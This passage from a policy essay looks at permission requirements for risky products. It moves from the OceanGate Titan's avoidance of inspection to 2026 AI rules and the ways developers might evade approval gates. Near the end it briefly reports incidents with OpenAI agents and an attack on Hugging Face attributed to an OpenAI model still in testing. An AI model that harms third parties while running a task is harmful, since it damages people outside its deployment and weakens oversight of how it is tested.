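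Rush was open about his opinion of safety rules. Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, which reproduces long passages from the US Coast Guard's report, quotes him as saying in 2021, "I've broken some rules to make this." According to the investigators, he claimed that classification societies, the independent bodies that check vessels against technical standards, impeded innovation, and that regulators were not up to his technical level. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist reported that Rush said in 2017 he could "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard became a problem.

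OceanGate's *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019) made a more careful argument, that most accidents at sea come from operators' mistakes and classification does not check how operators behave. The company added that approval of a new design could take years, and that educating outsiders about every innovation before real-world testing was "anathema to rapid innovation". It offered its own safeguard instead, a system that monitored the hull on every dive and would supposedly give the crew time to surface.

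People who knew the field disagreed. Outside reported that David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, urged the company to have the American Bureau of Shipping certify Titan. Rush fired him shortly after a January 2018 meeting about his concerns. Two months later, a letter drafted within the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, warned Rush of possible "catastrophic" results. The society's *Message From MTS Leadership* (2023) records that Rush and the chair of its submarine committee "agreed to disagree".

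Rush seems to have been a sincere dissenter. In the decision rule, his H included his own life, so he must have thought p was tiny. The threat of larger damages after an accident would probably have had little effect on him.

OceanGate avoided inspection in several ways. The Coast Guard found that it called its passengers "mission specialists" to get around the rules for small passenger vessels, Courthouse News reported. gCaptain's *Titan Tragedy Spurs Sweeping Safety Overhaul* reports that it exploited a vague legal category, the "Oceanographic Research Vessel". Former employees and mission specialists said the customers came purely for the ride, according to The Journal's *Titan submersible disaster CEO could have been charged criminally if he survived*. Titan also left from a Canadian port and dived in international waters, so the US Coast Guard did not oversee its Titanic dives, according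 to GeekWire.

Canada did not inspect Titan either. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the transport department knew Titan was operating from St. John's but did not know it was not registered in any country. The Bahamas requires classification for submersibles, and Titan's operator was a Bahamian subsidiary of OceanGate, but OceanGate never registered the vessel there. International guidelines for passenger submersibles had existed since 2001, but they bound only operators in countries that had written them into law.

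The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) called the deaths preventable. It mainly blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and also criticised the company's toxic workplace and the weak rules for novel vessels. In 2022 the monitoring system produced data that should have led OceanGate to act, but the company did nothing. OceanGate had given the final hull only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took passengers to 3,840 metres. In a passage quoted by CBS News, the report accused the company of "strategically creating and exploiting regulatory confusion".

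A compulsory certificate would probably have stopped these dives, because OceanGate did not know how long the hull would survive repeated trips to that depth. It might also have delayed a sound carbon-fibre hull for years, since no certification standard existed for that kind of structure. OceanGate's complaint that certification was slow was fair, but the company had no other good evidence that the hull was safe.

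A permission requirement constrains only those who cannot avoid it. The Canadian board therefore recommended making the international guidelines compulsory for any crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, enters Canadian waters or uses a Canadian support ship. Titan could operate without being registered in any country, but it needed a ship to tow it to the wreck. AI developers similarly depend on chips, data centres and large business customers, and a government could make access to any of these depend on the safety measure.

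### How close AI law comes to a gate

| | Before release | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer publishes its framework and a report | The law requires no approval, and the state can sue for penalties afterwards |
| EU AI Act | The developer must meet its safety duties but needs no permission | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| US federal scheme, 2026 | Developers "voluntarily" give the government early access | The government has used export controls |

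California's law does the least to make permission depend on the safety measure, because a developer that has published the required documents can release its model whatever officials think of the documents.

The European Commission can remove a company's access to the market, but normally only after a model's release. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. If Europe is worth $200 million to a company, a 2.5% chance of losing it would balance the cost of a $5 million test. But the model stays on sale until officials act, so they still need evidence against it and must be willing to remove a product people use.

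The US government came closest to requiring permission for model releases in 2026. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a June order in which President Trump told officials to develop a framework for giving the government access to new models for up to thirty days before release. The order said that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory licensing. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The controls barred foreigners from using Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

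Two weeks after the controls took effect, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". OpenAI complied, though RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) notes that the company had said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) cites a report on 8 July that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

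This is good evidence that a threat to market access can make a large AI developer accept a procedure it dislikes. It is weaker evidence about a developer that thinks the danger is imaginary. OpenAI objected to the process but not necessarily to its purpose, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* pointed out that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases. The administration was also in court with Anthropic over a separate Defense Department dispute, so OpenAI may have feared political retaliation as much as a safety rule.

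A more determined dissenter might have sued. Just Security argued that courts would quickly thwart a permit scheme that had no basis in statute. Secrecy also weakened the scheme. By mid-October the government still had not published the framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear even which models it covered. A company that does not know what evidence officials want cannot produce it, and may try to please them instead.

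### The case against gates

Examiners sometimes block safe products and sometimes approve dangerous ones. The test described earlier catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If one model in 100 is dangerous, a gate that uses this test stops eight dangerous models and about 50 safe ones in every 1,000. That could be justified if a dangerous release might kill thousands of people. A developer that thinks only one model in a million is dangerous expects the gate to block about 50 safe models in every 1,000 and bring almost no benefit, so it will object to the gate for the same reason it objected to the test.

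The harm from approving a dangerous drug is easier to see than the harm from delaying a good one. People injured by a dangerous drug can be identified and can hire lawyers, while patients who die during a delay usually never learn that the drug would have saved them. Critics of the FDA have long argued that this difference makes examiners too cautious.

Approval requirements can also protect established companies, which can afford long applications and get to know the examiners. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warned that licensing could become a "competitive moat" and preferred standards that practitioners develop from experience. But voluntary standards work worst for companies that reject the purpose of a test, because those companies have little reason to follow them.

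Governments could also abuse the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that an administration could demand concessions on what models are allowed to say. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, raised much the same fear and called for disclosure and judicial review. Publishing the criteria would help prevent this, and sceptical companies would also know exactly what they had to show.

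The most serious safety problem is an approval that overstates how safe something is. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, after leaving much of the work to Boeing's employees. A fault in a single sensor could cause new software to push the plane's nose down. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Airlines that bought the plane and passengers who boarded it had relied on the certificate, much as the Ministry of Defence had relied on the Nimrod's safety case.

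AI examiners would face this problem from the start. They could limit the damage by approving a model only for particular uses or for a few months at a time, and by stating which dangers the tests did not cover.

### Suing, lobbying and leaving

A company that cannot or does not want to meet a condition for permission can challenge the law that imposes it. xAI is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of the data they use to train generative AI, though this law concerns disclosure more than safety. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that xAI filed its complaint days before the law took effect and called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explained that xAI relies on constitutional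 protections for property and free speech.

On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend California's training-data transparency law, AB 2013, while xAI's case against it continued, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (filing quoted in Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule later in the year, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). If xAI won on free-speech grounds, other developers could try the same argument against the documents that SB 53 requires them to publish.

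xAI can keep selling its models while it sues over a disclosure law. If permission to sell depended on the safety measure, a company would normally have to stay off the market until it won, unless a judge suspended the rule. That would make suing much more expensive for a company whose product will be out of date in a year.

However, lobbying becomes more attractive when permission depends on a safety measure. A company would not spend $100 million to avoid a $5 million test, but it might spend that much to avoid reviews that it expects to cost $150 million each. In 2025 Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were already among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

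A developer can also leave a market to avoid its rules. In Europe it would have to give up its customers, not just move its headquarters, because the Commission's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model there, as Stan reported. Some developers might do so. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because the regulatory environment was too "unpredictable".

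Publishing a model's weights is a more effective way to avoid the permission requirement. Anyone can then download and run the model, and the developer could not recall the copies even if a regulator ordered it to. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The American scheme left out open models, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a lobbyist who said the scheme was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen.

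Finally, a developer can use a model internally without releasing it. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the model mainly responsible. To cover such cases, a government would have to require approval earlier, for example before a developer runs a hacking test with the model's safety filters switched off. That rule would be harder to enforce, because a test inside a company is much less visible than a product launch.
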